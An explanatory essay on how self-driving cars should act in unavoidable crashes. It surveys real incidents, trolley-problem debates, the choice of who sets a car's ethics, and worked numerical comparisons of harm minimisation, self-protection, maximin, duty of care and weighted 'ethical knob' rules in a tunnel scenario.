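# How self-driving cars with different ethical principles should act when a crash cannot be avoided

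## Why would a self-driving car need an ethical principle, and why might cars differ?

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate without a human driver. The software tracks nearby people and vehicles through sensors, predicts where each will be over the next few seconds, and picks a path between them. Nearly always, some path puts nobody in serious danger, but in an unavoidable crash every manoeuvre still open to the car carries a serious risk of harm to someone. One manoeuvre may endanger the car's occupants, while another endangers a cyclist or the family in the next lane. Whichever one the software chooses, it is following a rule that has ethical content, even if its programmers never thought of it that way.

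Legal scholars took up the problem in the early 2010s and philosophers from 2014, according to *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (Nyholm, 2018). Most asked what rule a car should follow. A further difficulty arises if cars on the same road follow different rules.

### Why some crashes stay unavoidable

In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) argued that better sensors and faster computers will not remove the need for an ethical principle, and he assumed near-perfect cars to make the point. Part of his argument rests on physics. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. On a dry road, where hard braking slows a car by about 8 metres per second each second, a car needs some 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 48 metres from 100 km/h. Suppose a child steps out 5 metres ahead of the slower car. Even if the car brakes instantly, it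 will still be moving at about 38 km/h when it reaches her. The car's mass makes that impact dangerous, and its speed limits how sharply it can swerve to avoid her.

A crash can also become unavoidable because of what others on the road do. Robotics researchers use the term "inevitable collision state" for a situation in which a robot will hit something whatever it does next. A planner can check that none of its intended paths leads into one. This check works if everything else on the road behaves predictably, but pedestrians, human drivers and deer do not. The planner therefore has to rely on a model of what they will probably do and avoid situations with moderate or high risk. If one of them does something unexpected, the car can still crash. To guarantee that this never happened, a maker would have to build a car that drove very slowly past every parked van in case someone stepped out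 from behind it.

Some collisions are entirely outside the car's control. Goodall imagined an automated car waiting at a traffic signal, hemmed in by other vehicles, as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. A similar crash happened in Phoenix on 16 November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*, an entry in an incident database, a speeding vehicle hit a stationary driverless taxi run by Waymo and pushed it into a second one. Three people went to hospital. In a milder crash in Denver in August, a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo that, by the company's account, was yielding to a pedestrian. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, reported that police cited the driver for following too closely.

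A child has also stepped out in front of a real self-driving car. On 23 January 2026 a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near a school in Santa Monica, California, and crossed quickly between two vehicles in a queue, into the path of a Waymo travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). These facts come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the US government. The girl reported minor injuries. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo put the speed at impact below 6 mph and estimated, from its own model, that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. One can fairly ask whether a slower approach past a school at drop-off time would have prevented the collision,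 since a crash that is unavoidable once a child appears may have been avoidable seconds earlier.

A self-driving car cannot rely on handing control to a human when things go wrong, because people respond too slowly. Goodall cites US road-design guidance under which a driver at 100 km/h needs 200 to 400 metres, or roughly 7 to 14 seconds, to take in an unusual situation and respond. Those figures are for complicated manoeuvres and are at the upper end, but a crash may give less than a few seconds' warning. Drivers may also not be paying attention. On a closed test track, drivers of partly automated cars looked away and read more than a comparison group did. An alarm sensitive enough to catch every danger would also go off in safe situations, and drivers would learn to ignore it. A fully driverless taxi has no driver to take over. The car in Santa Monica was empty, and the Waymo employee who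 assisted it from Michigan did so after the collision, by calling the emergency services and later giving the car directions to the kerb.

### A choice made in advance

As far as anyone has reported, the cars in the three crashes above did not have to choose between people. Goodall describes a case in which a car does. An automated car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive left off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but involves no other vehicle. It can hit the bus head-on, causing a moderate crash that involves both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right. Nobody is hurt if the bus driver corrects in time, but that is unlikely. Otherwise, the vehicles collide with only part of their fronts overlapping, which tends to injure people more than a full frontal collision.

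The software can estimate how likely each outcome is, but to rank the three paths it also needs a number for how bad each outcome would be, which sensors can't provide. Someone has to decide how an injury on the bus compares with an injury in the car, and how either compares with a death. Goodall calls the probabilities the technically hard part of the calculation and the severities the morally hard part.

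A human driver facing the bus has perhaps a second to react. If she turns the wheel the wrong way, most people will put it down to panic and forgive her. Goodall points out that the car's response comes from logic that someone wrote months or years earlier. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) argue that it is misleading to say cars make "split-second decisions", because the morally important decision happens at the planning stage. The people making it have time, advice and information, so they can't use panic as an excuse. They are also setting a policy, because a rule in the planner, unlike a driver's reflex, applies to every similar crash in every car that runs it.

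The difference may even change which principle is right. Before any crash, nobody knows who will be in the car and who will be on the pavement. Nyholm and Smids note that aiming for the fewest expected deaths can look reasonable from that position, even to someone who would hesitate to judge a frightened driver by the same standard. They also think that a company that releases a car without deciding how it should respond has knowingly given up a responsibility to control what happens in traffic.

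### The trolley problem

Discussions of these choices nearly always draw on thought experiments that Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you pull a switch to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. Most people think it is permissible to pull the switch. In a second version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people think this is impermissible, even though it would also kill one person to save five. For Thomson, the trolley problem is the task of explaining why the two cases differ.

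Nyholm and Smids describe a crash that resembles the trolley problem: a truck swerves towards a self-driving car with five passengers, and the car can escape only by mounting the pavement, where it will hit an elderly pedestrian. They then give three reasons for not relying on the comparison.

- **Too few factors.** The person at the switch may consider five lives, one life and a lever. The engineers, lawyers, citizens and others who settle a car's programming can take anything relevant into account, and should.
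- **No responsibility.** Trolley cases set aside who is to blame and who is liable. After a real crash those are among the first things anyone asks. The philosophers Frances Kamm and Antti Kauppinen have since pressed a related point, which Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, summarises: if one person's recklessness caused the danger, it may be fair for that person to bear more of the risk, whereas the people on the trolley tracks are all equally innocent.
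- **Certain outcomes.** At the switch you know exactly who will die. The car with five passengers has only estimates. The truck's load is unknown, its driver may brake half a second before impact, and the pedestrian may jump clear. Many people who would refuse to kill him for certain might accept a 1% chance of killing him to save five, and trolley cases never put that question.

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replied that trolley cases are still useful for testing principles, much as the ideal gas law helps to predict how real gases behave even though no real gas is ideal. To test the claim that avoiding harm is all that matters in a crash, Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car could accelerate into him, killing him and saving the crowd, or it could brake. If only the total harm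 counts, the car must kill him. Most people would find that too much to require, so something else must count as well, perhaps the difference between doing harm and allowing it. That difference remains when more factors are added to the case. It also remains when the outcomes are uncertain, because a calculation with probabilities still needs an account of which outcomes are bad and how bad they are.

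Keeling agrees, though, that trolley verdicts are no use as instructions for a car, since they presuppose knowledge the car will not have and explicit rules that much of today's software lacks. The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear. Nyholm and Smids's account of what trolley cases leave out is persuasive, and so is Keeling's account of what the cases can still show. Nyholm himself wrote in 2023 that the comparison with trolley cases is bound to be useful, if only because listing the differences makes clear what matters in real crashes.

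Such dilemmas are probably rare, but Goodall's bridge example shows that they are possible. Rebecca Davnall, whose argument Nyholm reports, holds that if a car in working order has something within its braking distance, braking hard in a straight line is always safer than swerving. If she is right, many of the imagined dilemmas would not arise. But Goodall observes that braking and swerving together often work better at highway speeds, and braking alone is a poor response to an oncoming bus.

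### Ethics settings, and how cars come to differ

The rule or weights by which a car's software chooses between manoeuvres that put different people at risk is its ethics setting. One setting might protect the occupants first, another might minimise harm in total. The debate over who controls it has produced three arrangements, which Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, sets side by side:

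| Arrangement | Who decides | What it means for the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Personal ethics setting | Each owner or user | Cars may differ from one another |
| Mandatory ethics setting | The state | All cars follow the same setting |
| No ethics setting | Nobody | No car has a rule for choosing one life over another |

Bracanović, who defends the last of these, assumes that people with a free choice would mostly choose selfishly and that a state would choose impartially. These predictions are best kept separate from the definitions, since an owner could pick a generous setting and a legislature could pass a law that favours passengers. There are also intermediate schemes, and *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* argues for a hybrid with defaults fixed by law. A car with no ethics setting can still harm people. If it always stays in its lane and brakes, it puts whoever is in front of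 it or inside it at risk, without comparing them.

Cars could come to follow different ethical principles in several ways. One is for owners to choose the principle, and the others don't require anyone to offer the public a choice. The philosopher Jason Millar has argued that a car should act as a "proxy" for its owner's moral outlook, and *Accidents Involving Autonomous Vehicles* proposes an "Ethical Knob" that lets the passenger pick the principle.

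Makers can also set different policies. In 2016 a Mercedes representative, Christoph von Hugo, told an interviewer that the company's self-driving cars would always put their occupants first. He withdrew the remark after an outcry, but a rival might have given a different answer. Cars could also differ between countries because of national law. Germany was early to pass an act on autonomous driving, in 2021, and Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, writes of its "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. The act does contain some binding rules. A car's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority, and where a danger to human lives cannot be avoided, it may not weigh people by personal characteristics such as age. Another country might write a different rule, since surveys find that people in different countries disagree about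 whom a car should spare, including whether to put the young before the old.

The last and least visible way a car can acquire an ethical principle is by learning it from data. Keeling distinguishes software that follows explicit rules from software whose behaviour comes from a trained neural network, a program that adjusts many internal numbers until its output fits the examples it has been given. A network trained on recordings of human drivers will pick up how much room they leave a cyclist, and how hard they brake for a pedestrian when another car is close behind. Each habit shifts risk from one person to another, so two companies with different recordings can end up with cars that distribute risk differently, though neither company chose an ethics for them. This also complicates the idea of having no ethics setting, because a maker could sincerely promise not to program any preference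 between people and still sell a car that has learned one. Someone would have to test how the car behaves to find that preference, because reading the code would not reveal it.

Self-driving cars with different ethics settings on the same roads form a mixed fleet. This differs from mixed traffic, in which self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. The Phoenix crash happened in mixed traffic, but the two self-driving cars that collided belonged to the same operator. A city that banned human drivers would still have a mixed fleet if its cars came from makers with different policies. Mixed fleets and mixed traffic will probably occur together for the foreseeable future. Nyholm and Smids thought mixed traffic posed the greater risk of collisions, because people and self-driving cars have trouble communicating with each other. They wrote only a footnote about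 cars with different accident-algorithms, saying that the differences would make coordination harder and reduce safety.

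## What does each principle tell a car to do in the same crash?

Cars with different ethics settings would behave alike most of the time. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) expects a car to steer towards free space and stop, whichever of the main principles it follows. One car might pass slightly nearer a cyclist, and another slightly nearer a van. The large differences appear when there is no free space left and the car cannot avoid a crash.

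### One crash, three manoeuvres

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who argue for a mandatory ethics setting, described a self-driving car following a school bus through a tunnel. The bus stops without warning, too close for the car to stop in time. The car can brake in its lane and hit the bus, steer left and push a passing car into the tunnel wall, or drive into the wall.

Suppose also that the bus carries 30 children, the passing car carries two people and the self-driving car carries one. The risks of death in the table are illustrative rather than taken from crash data, and they leave out the bus driver.

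| Manoeuvre | Risk to the occupant | Risk to others | Expected deaths | Highest risk to any one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake into the bus | 5% | 10% for each of 30 children | 3.05 | 10% |
| Push the passing car | 5% | 90% for each of 2 people | 1.85 | 90% |
| Hit the wall | 90% | None | 0.90 | 90% |

Expected harm would normally include injuries, weighted by severity. For simplicity, the figures here include only deaths and weight every life equally. Braking gives 30 × 0.10 + 0.05 = 3.05 expected deaths, steering left gives 2 × 0.90 + 0.05 = 1.85, and hitting the wall gives 0.90.

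A real car would have to estimate these risks in a fraction of a second, and Leben sketches how it might. For each person in a possible collision, the software takes the relative speed, the angle of impact and how well protected the person is. It also uses the person's age and body size, or average values if it can't detect them. It then uses a large database of past crashes to turn these inputs into a risk between 0 and 1, which Leben calls an h-value. If the car has one occupant, a path that hits a cyclist has two h-values, and a path that hits a car with three people in it has four.

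The moral choice is how the software combines several h-values into one score for each path. Leben imagines a path that carries a risk of 80 for a cyclist and 10 for the car's own occupant. Under the simplest form of harm minimisation, the car would add the two and score the path at 90. Under the simplest form of maximin, it would use the higher figure, 80, and under the simplest form of self-protection, it would count only its occupant's risk, 10.

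*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) stresses that machines only run algorithms. A car that does this arithmetic is therefore not deliberating about right and wrong. Engineers use the structure of a moral theory to limit what the car does, and the people affected judge the result.

### Harm minimisation: hit the wall

A harm-minimising car adds up the expected harm to everyone for each manoeuvre and takes the one with the lowest total. Harm to its occupant counts the same as harm to each child on the bus, so in the tunnel the car hits the wall, even though this has a 90% chance of killing the occupant.

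*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) traces this proposal to Goodall, who in 2014 knew of no published research on how a highly automated car should crash. The paper's main objection is that nobody can predict the outcome of a collision several seconds ahead accurately enough to make the calculation the proposal requires.

The tunnel case gives some idea of how much errors in the risk estimates matter. The car should choose the wall over the passing car unless the risk to each person in that car is below 42.5%. The preference for the wall over the bus is much easier to reverse. The car should brake instead if the risk to each child is below about 2.8%, rather than the assumed 10%. At 2%, for example, braking would cause only 0.65 expected deaths. Software that overestimated the children's risk by a few percentage points could therefore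 drive its occupant into a wall needlessly.

Designers can't avoid the problem by refusing to weigh collisions. As Leben points out, treating every obstacle as equally bad to hit amounts to assuming that a person matters no more than a bollard. But that doesn't show that the estimates are good enough to justify a 90% risk to the occupant, and a cautious designer might want a wide margin before letting a car act on them.

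Another objection concerns a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. A harm-minimising car hits the one with the helmet because she is more likely to survive. Jesse Kirkpatrick, a motorcyclist himself, complained in *Slate* in 2016 that this penalises responsible riders and gives them a reason to ride without a helmet. Leben's own maximin rule also tends to target the rider with the helmet, and he answers the complaint in two parts.

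Leben calls the worry about incentives silly, and he is surely right. Helmets reduce deaths by 22 to 42%, according to US government figures that Kirkpatrick quotes, whereas hardly any rider will ever meet a car that has to choose between two motorcyclists. Refusing a helmet because of such a car would be like refusing a seat belt because belts occasionally injure people.

His answer on fairness is less convincing. He says the car does not "target" or "punish" anyone, because the program is designed to protect whoever is worst off, and that a rule is fair by definition if people would accept it without knowing their own position. But the car hits the rider because she wore a helmet, and his argument will persuade only someone who already accepts the rule.

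### Self-protection: push the passing car

A self-protective car puts the people inside it first. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (2019) gives an exact version of this rule, based on a policy that Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes announced and then withdrew. The car may not take any action that is certain to kill one or more people inside it, beyond the deaths that nothing could prevent. If the rule also counted people outside the car, it would be a form of harm minimisation.

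In the tunnel, this version gives the car no way to choose among the three manoeuvres, because none of them is certain to kill anyone. The car needs a version that uses probabilities and selects the manoeuvre with the lowest risk to its occupants. That rules out the wall, but braking and steering left both carry a 5% risk to the occupants, so the car also needs a tie-breaker. If the tie-breaker is the fewest expected deaths, the car steers left, and the two people in the passing car will probably die.

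The obvious objection is that the rule puts the occupant first however small the benefit and however great the harm to others. If the occupant's risk from braking were 4.9%, the options would no longer tie, and the car would brake into the bus. That would add about 1.2 expected deaths to reduce the occupant's risk by 0.1 percentage points. Estimates from real sensors would almost never tie exactly, so the tie-breaker would rarely apply. A designer could treat risks within, say, one percentage point of each other as equal, but the car would then give up a little of the occupant's safety to protect other people, which strict self-protection forbids.

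Von Hugo's defence of the rule, which Leben quotes, was that if you know you can save at least one person, you should "save the one in the car". This argument from knowledge has some merit, because a maker knows its own seat belts and airbags much better than it knows who is in the next lane or what will happen to them. But while uncertainty about other people is a reason to give less weight to unreliable estimates, it doesn't justify ignoring a 90% risk to two people.

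Nyholm sets out a defence of self-protective cars based on utilitarianism, the theory that we should bring about the most happiness overall. Many people may be afraid to ride in a car that might sacrifice them. If they keep driving themselves instead, and self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers, more people will die on the roads. A utilitarian might therefore recommend self-protective cars, because attracting people to them would save more lives than would be lost in the rare crashes where the cars put their passengers first.

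The argument depends on how many people would really refuse a harm-minimising car and how much safer the self-driving cars are. Someone may also want the fewest deaths overall without wanting each car to try to minimise deaths in each crash.

### Maximin: brake into the bus

The maximin rule comes from John Rawls, the American political philosopher. Rawls asked what rules people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. He thought they would raise the position of the worst-off person as high as possible, in case they turned out to be that person. Leben applies this to crashes, with the chance of survival as the measure of how well off someone is. His procedure has three steps:

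1. For each manoeuvre, find the lowest chance of survival that it leaves anyone.
2. Keep the manoeuvre for which this lowest chance is highest.
3. If two or more tie, delete one lowest value from each and compare again. If they still tie when no values remain, choose at random.

If the car brakes in the tunnel, the worst-off people are the children, who each have a 90% chance of survival. Each of the other two manoeuvres leaves someone with only a 10% chance. The maximin car therefore brakes and hits the bus.

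Step three corrects Leben's earlier version of the rule. In the trolley case, where either one person or five people die, the worst-off person dies on both tracks. The earlier version would have excluded every death from the comparison, leaving nothing to compare, and the choice would have been random. The version in Leben's book, which economists call leximin, cancels one death on each side. That leaves four deaths on one side and none on the other, so the rule favors saving the five. In the tunnel, the same step ranks the wall second, ahead of the passing car, because steering left leaves a second person with a 10% chance and the wall does not.

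The three principles rank the options so differently that each one's first choice is another's last. A harm-minimising car ranks the wall first, the passing car second and the bus last. A self-protective car ranks the passing car first, the bus second and the wall last. A maximin car ranks the bus first, the wall second and the passing car last.

Critics mostly object that maximin ignores how many people are harmed. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a blog post on Leben's original paper, gives the example of a car that can either brake and hit four pedestrians or swerve into a wall with its one passenger. Each pedestrian has a 5% chance of survival if the car brakes, and the passenger has a 1% chance if it swerves. Maximin tells the car to brake because 5% is better than 1%, although braking will probably kill four people instead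 of one. If the percentages were swapped, maximin would tell the car to swerve. A harm-minimising car would swerve in both cases.

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) uses the veil of ignorance to argue against maximin. In its example, a car can go straight on, with a 90% risk of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 60% risk of killing each of three passers-by. Maximin chooses the swerve because it lowers the highest risk anyone faces from 90% to 60%. But someone behind the veil, equally likely to be any of the four, would face a 45% chance of death if the car swerved and 22.5% if it went straight on, so it is hard to see why she would agree to the swerve.

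The same calculation applies to the tunnel case, where 33 people are at risk. Someone with an equal chance of being any of them would face about a 9.2% risk of death if the car braked and 2.7% if it hit the wall.

Leben replies that this calculation lets small losses to many people outweigh a terrible loss to one. He holds that the rule must be acceptable to each person separately, and that the number of people matters only when their losses are equally bad. On this view, the occupant has a stronger complaint about a 90% risk than any one child in the bus has about a 10% risk. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Leben also points out that any moral rule will give some counterintuitive answers if a car follows it consistently.

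The reply would be stronger if the losses were certain injuries. Contissa and colleagues imagine a choice between paralysing one person's legs and causing three people to lose one leg each. They say sparing the first person might be fairer, though they call this very debatable. Risks of death are different, because someone who dies after a 10% risk has lost as much as someone who dies after a 90% risk.

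Maximin can favor a different option when it is applied to what finally happens to the worst-off person instead of to the risks beforehand. If the risks in the tunnel are independent, the chance that at least one person dies is about 96% with braking, 99% with steering left and 90% with the wall. A maximin rule applied to outcomes would therefore favor the wall, where a death is least likely. Leben needs a reason for applying the rule to risks, and "protect the worst-off" is not enough by itself.

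Nyholm reports that Geoff Keeling thinks Leben misreads Rawls and is wrong about what it would be rational to choose. Nyholm himself objects that self-interest behind a veil of ignorance is the wrong place to start. He argues that after a fatal crash people will want to know which moral value justified what the car did, and "you would have agreed to it" does not name one.

### Duty of care: ask who caused the danger

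Harm minimisation, self-protection and maximin all compare outcomes. Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White, whose work Nyholm also reports, argue that minimising harm overlooks how far each person is involved in a dangerous situation, and that this involvement should affect the person's rights. The duty-of-care rule makes a similar distinction, but it draws on American traffic law.

D'Amato and colleagues, among them the Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes and several collaborators at Ford, treat traffic law and the court decisions around it as a social contract. Every road user owes the others a duty of care. A self-driving car has three obligations, and an earlier one overrides a later one:

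1. Maintain its duty of care to all road users.
2. Actively avoid harm.
3. Follow the traffic code.

US traffic codes already require much of the duty of care: staying in lane until it is safe to leave it, keeping a reasonable distance from the vehicle ahead and driving at a reasonable speed for the conditions. The order of the rules settles many conflicts between them. If a cyclist suddenly enters the car's lane and there is no oncoming traffic, the car may cross a double yellow line to avoid the cyclist, because avoiding harm ranks above the traffic code. The car may not cross the line if another car is coming, because the duty of care to the people in that other car ranks above both.

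In an interview, Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes said that a self-driving car still owes care to somebody who breaches their duty, for example by running a red light. The car should do everything physically possible to avoid a collision, but "without dragging anybody else into it". If a collision is unavoidable, the car does not compare the likely injuries and hits the person who breached their duty rather than someone uninvolved.

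Applied to the tunnel, this rule forbids steering left, because the people in the passing car have done nothing wrong. The choice between the bus and the wall depends on how the danger arose:

- **The bus driver caused it**, perhaps by cutting in and then stopping. The car brakes as hard as it can and hits the bus. The wall would not involve another road user, but Gerdes counts the passengers among those to whom the car has obligations, and he calls the idea of sacrificing them unpalatable.
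- **The self-driving car caused it** by following too closely. This is what people usually assume about a rear-end crash. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) treats the vehicle behind as responsible, as insurers do when they settle claims. If the conflict belongs with whoever created it, the wall looks more fitting than the bus, even though the occupant has probably done nothing wrong either.
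- **Nobody caused it.** A rock fell in front of the bus. Gerdes mentions mechanical failures, fallen trees and sinkholes as things that can still produce a crash, but the solution he gives in the interview is for crashes that a road user causes.

Gerdes would say that the second case should not happen, because a car that upholds its duty of care keeps enough distance to stop. This approach usefully directs engineers' attention to the seconds before the crash, when the car can still avoid it. But a rule for unavoidable crashes also has to cover cars that have made a mistake.

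A harder problem is that the person who caused the danger may not be the one who gets hurt. When a bus driver cuts in, 30 children bear the risk, whereas a cyclist who swerves into traffic bears it himself. Braking also has the most expected deaths of the three manoeuvres, but that makes no difference under the rule. If each child's risk were 95% instead of 10%, even a maximin car would switch to the wall, while a duty-of-care car, on the reading above, would still brake, with 28.55 expected deaths.

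Gerdes answers that people who follow the rules can know that a self-driving car will not swerve into them to save someone else. The car also needs no forecast of injuries, which he thinks nobody could make reliably. He adds that a company whose car killed one person to save five would probably face heavy liability, since nothing in the existing social contract permits it. These arguments make a good case for sparing the passing car, but a much weaker one for hitting the bus, because the children on it followed the rules too.

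The rule also leaves makers some discretion in turning "reasonable" into a number of metres. In *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, Gerdes says a simple model can help with this while leaving developers some freedom to vary. Two duty-of-care cars from different companies could therefore keep different distances from the same bus, and only one might end up in an unavoidable crash.

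### The ethical knob as a formula

Contissa and colleagues describe an "ethical knob" that sets how far a car favours its passengers over other people. It starts as a switch with three positions: altruistic, where the car always sacrifices its own passengers to save others; impartial, where it minimises deaths; and egoistic, where it always saves its passengers. Because real crashes involve probabilities, they then replace the switch with a dial that ranges continuously from full self-sacrifice to full self-protection. The dial gives harm to the occupant a weight w, between 0 and 1, and harm to anyone else a weight of 1 − w. The car multiplies each person's risk of death by the relevant weight, adds up the results and takes the manoeuvre with the lowest total.

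In the paper's example, the passenger's life has a weight (w) of 0.6 and a stranger's has 0.4, so the passenger counts one and a half times as much. Swerving carries a 50% risk of killing the passenger, and driving on carries a 90% risk of killing one other person. The weighted risks are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for driving on, so the car swerves. If the risk to the other person falls to 70%, the weighted risk of driving on drops to 0.28 and the car drives on. An impartial car would still swerve, because 50% is less than 70%.

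For the tunnel the three costs are:

- **Brake into the bus:** 0.05w + 3(1 − w)
- **Push the passing car:** 0.05w + 1.8(1 − w)
- **Hit the wall:** 0.9w

Hitting the wall has the lowest weighted total when w is low. Steering left has a lower total than the wall when 0.05w + 1.8(1 − w) is less than 0.9w, which means w is greater than 1.8 ÷ 2.65, or about 0.68.

| Weight on the occupant (w) | Brake | Push left | Wall | The car's choice |
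|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.525 | 0.925 | 0.450 | Wall |
| 0.6 | 1.230 | 0.750 | 0.540 | Wall |
| 0.7 | 0.935 | 0.575 | 0.630 | Push left |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.225 | 0.810 | Push left |

The car switches from sparing the strangers to sparing its occupant when the occupant's life counts for about 2.1 times a stranger's. If a passenger counted her own life double, the car would still drive her into the wall, but a slightly more selfish setting would instead put two strangers at a 90% risk. A small change in the setting can therefore reverse what the car does, and a passenger choosing a setting at home could not know where that switch would come in a future crash.

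No setting of the knob makes braking the single best choice. Braking and steering left carry the same risk for the occupant, but braking has more expected deaths outside the car, so it is worse than steering left at every value of w except 1, where the two tie. The knob can therefore represent harm minimisation, self-protection and the degrees between them, but not maximin, which Contissa and colleagues discuss as a separate way of combining the risks. It also can't account for who caused the danger. To include either, a designer would have to change the formula or combine it with other principles.

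Very selfish settings can be as disproportionate as strict self-protection. At w = 0.99, the occupant's life counts 99 times as much as anyone else's. If swerving carries a 2% risk of death for the occupant and driving on is certain to kill a pedestrian, the weighted harm is 0.0198 for swerving and 0.01 for driving on, so the car drives on and kills the pedestrian. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would excuse this. They think legislators or courts should limit how selfish a setting can be, and that a manufacturer would share liability with the passenger if its knob allowed illegal settings. They also expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings.

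### Ranking concerns instead of weighing them

A team at the University of Sheffield proposed a system that needs no numerical weights. Millan Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse (2020), in *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles*, let the user pick one of six ethical theories on the car's screen. The car keeps the choice in memory and consults it only if it can find no safe manoeuvre. Each theory puts the same eight concerns in a different order:

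- harm as few people as possible
- do not harm the car's own passengers
- do not harm people outside the vehicle, meaning pedestrians and bystanders
- inflict as little damage as possible on any one person
- do not harm other vehicles with passengers in them
- do not harm children or incapacitated people inside the car
- do not harm animals
- do not hit objects

Every theory ranks animals and objects last, but the theories differ in their top concerns. The table below shows those concerns and what each theory would have the car do in the tunnel if the car treats them as a strict ranking.

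| Theory | Leading concerns, in order | Manoeuvre in the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Fewest people harmed; least damage to any one person | Wall |
| Distributive justice (Rawls) | Least damage to any one person; fewest people harmed | Brake |
| Deontology (duties and rights) | Pedestrians and bystanders; children or incapacitated people in the car; fewest people harmed | Wall |
| Kantian ethics | Pedestrians and bystanders; fewest people harmed | Wall |
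| Altruism | Pedestrians and bystanders; own passengers; fewest people harmed | Push left |
| Ethical egoism | Own passengers; pedestrians and bystanders; fewest people harmed | Push left, if the system allowed it |

Several of the orderings depend on a judgement about consent. Under deontology, a healthy adult who gets into a self-driving car has accepted some risk, while a child has not, so children in the car rank near the top and adult passengers fifth. The Sheffield team allows egoism only when the number of people outside the car equals the number of passengers, because the team holds that one life can't count for more than two. The numbers in the tunnel are unequal, so the egoistic setting would not be available there.

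The strangest result is that the altruistic setting makes the car do the same as the self-protective one. There are no pedestrians in the tunnel, so the car moves on to its second priority, its own passengers, and avoids the wall. It then chooses the manoeuvre that harms fewer people and pushes the passing car. This happens because the system puts people in other vehicles in a separate category and ranks them fifth. A separate legal limit, which forbids trading two or more lives for one, would presumably stop the manoeuvre. Even so, a user who chose "altruism" expecting the car to put all strangers first would be mistaken, because the setting puts only pedestrians ahead of the car's passengers.

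A ranking also doesn't account for how likely each harm is. "Harm as few people as possible" leads to the same choice whether each child's risk is 10% or 1%, although a harm-minimising car would brake at 1%. Millan Blanquel and colleagues had not tested their rankings in a simulation when they published, and named that as the next step.

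## Can one car combine several principles?

Each principle led to a result in the tunnel case that its critics find hard to accept, so a designer might want a car that combines several. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) argue in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles* that frameworks built on a single ethical theory miss much of how people decide and lead to conflicting outcomes. Franziska Poszler, a business ethicist at the Technical University of Munich quoted in European Scientist, thinks that work on traditional theories reached "a dead end" because in many traffic situations a car cannot avoid violating some principle.

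A car that combines several principles needs a rule for when they conflict. Its designers can give each manoeuvre a weighted score across the principles, rank the principles in strict order of priority, or forbid some manoeuvres outright and have the car choose the best of the rest.

### Two principles, three different choices

Suppose a cyclist falls in front of a self-driving car carrying one person, and the car is too close to stop. It can brake and hit the cyclist, steer partly around her and hit a parked lorry, or swerve into an oncoming minibus with five people in it. The risks of death are again illustrative.

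| Manoeuvre | Who is at risk | Expected deaths | Highest risk to any one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | Cyclist 30% | 0.30 | 30% |
| Strike the lorry | Cyclist 15%, occupant 20% | 0.35 | 20% |
| Swerve into the minibus | Occupant 10%, each of 5 others 10% | 0.60 | 10% |

The designers want to keep both expected deaths and the highest individual risk low. If the car adds the two figures with equal weights, braking scores 0.60, striking the lorry 0.55 and swerving into the minibus 0.70, so the car strikes the lorry. It would not have done so under either principle alone. The choice depends on the weights. If expected deaths have a weight of 1, the car brakes when the weight on the highest risk is below 0.5, strikes the lorry when it is between 0.5 and 2.5, and swerves into the minibus when it is above 2.5.

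If the car follows a strict order with expected deaths first, it brakes, because braking has the lowest total, 0.30. The highest individual risk would only break ties, so it would rarely matter, and a strict order of two measured quantities is close to having one principle. A strict order works better when the higher-ranked items have yes-or-no answers, as in the duty-of-care approach, where a car either stays within its duty to other road users or does not.

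The designers could instead forbid any manoeuvre that puts someone at more than a 15% risk of death, and have the car choose the remaining manoeuvre with the fewest expected deaths. At that limit, the only permitted manoeuvre is to strike the minibus. With a limit of 25% the car would strike the lorry, and with a limit of 35% it would brake. With a limit of 5% no manoeuvre would be permitted, so a system of prohibitions needs a fallback.

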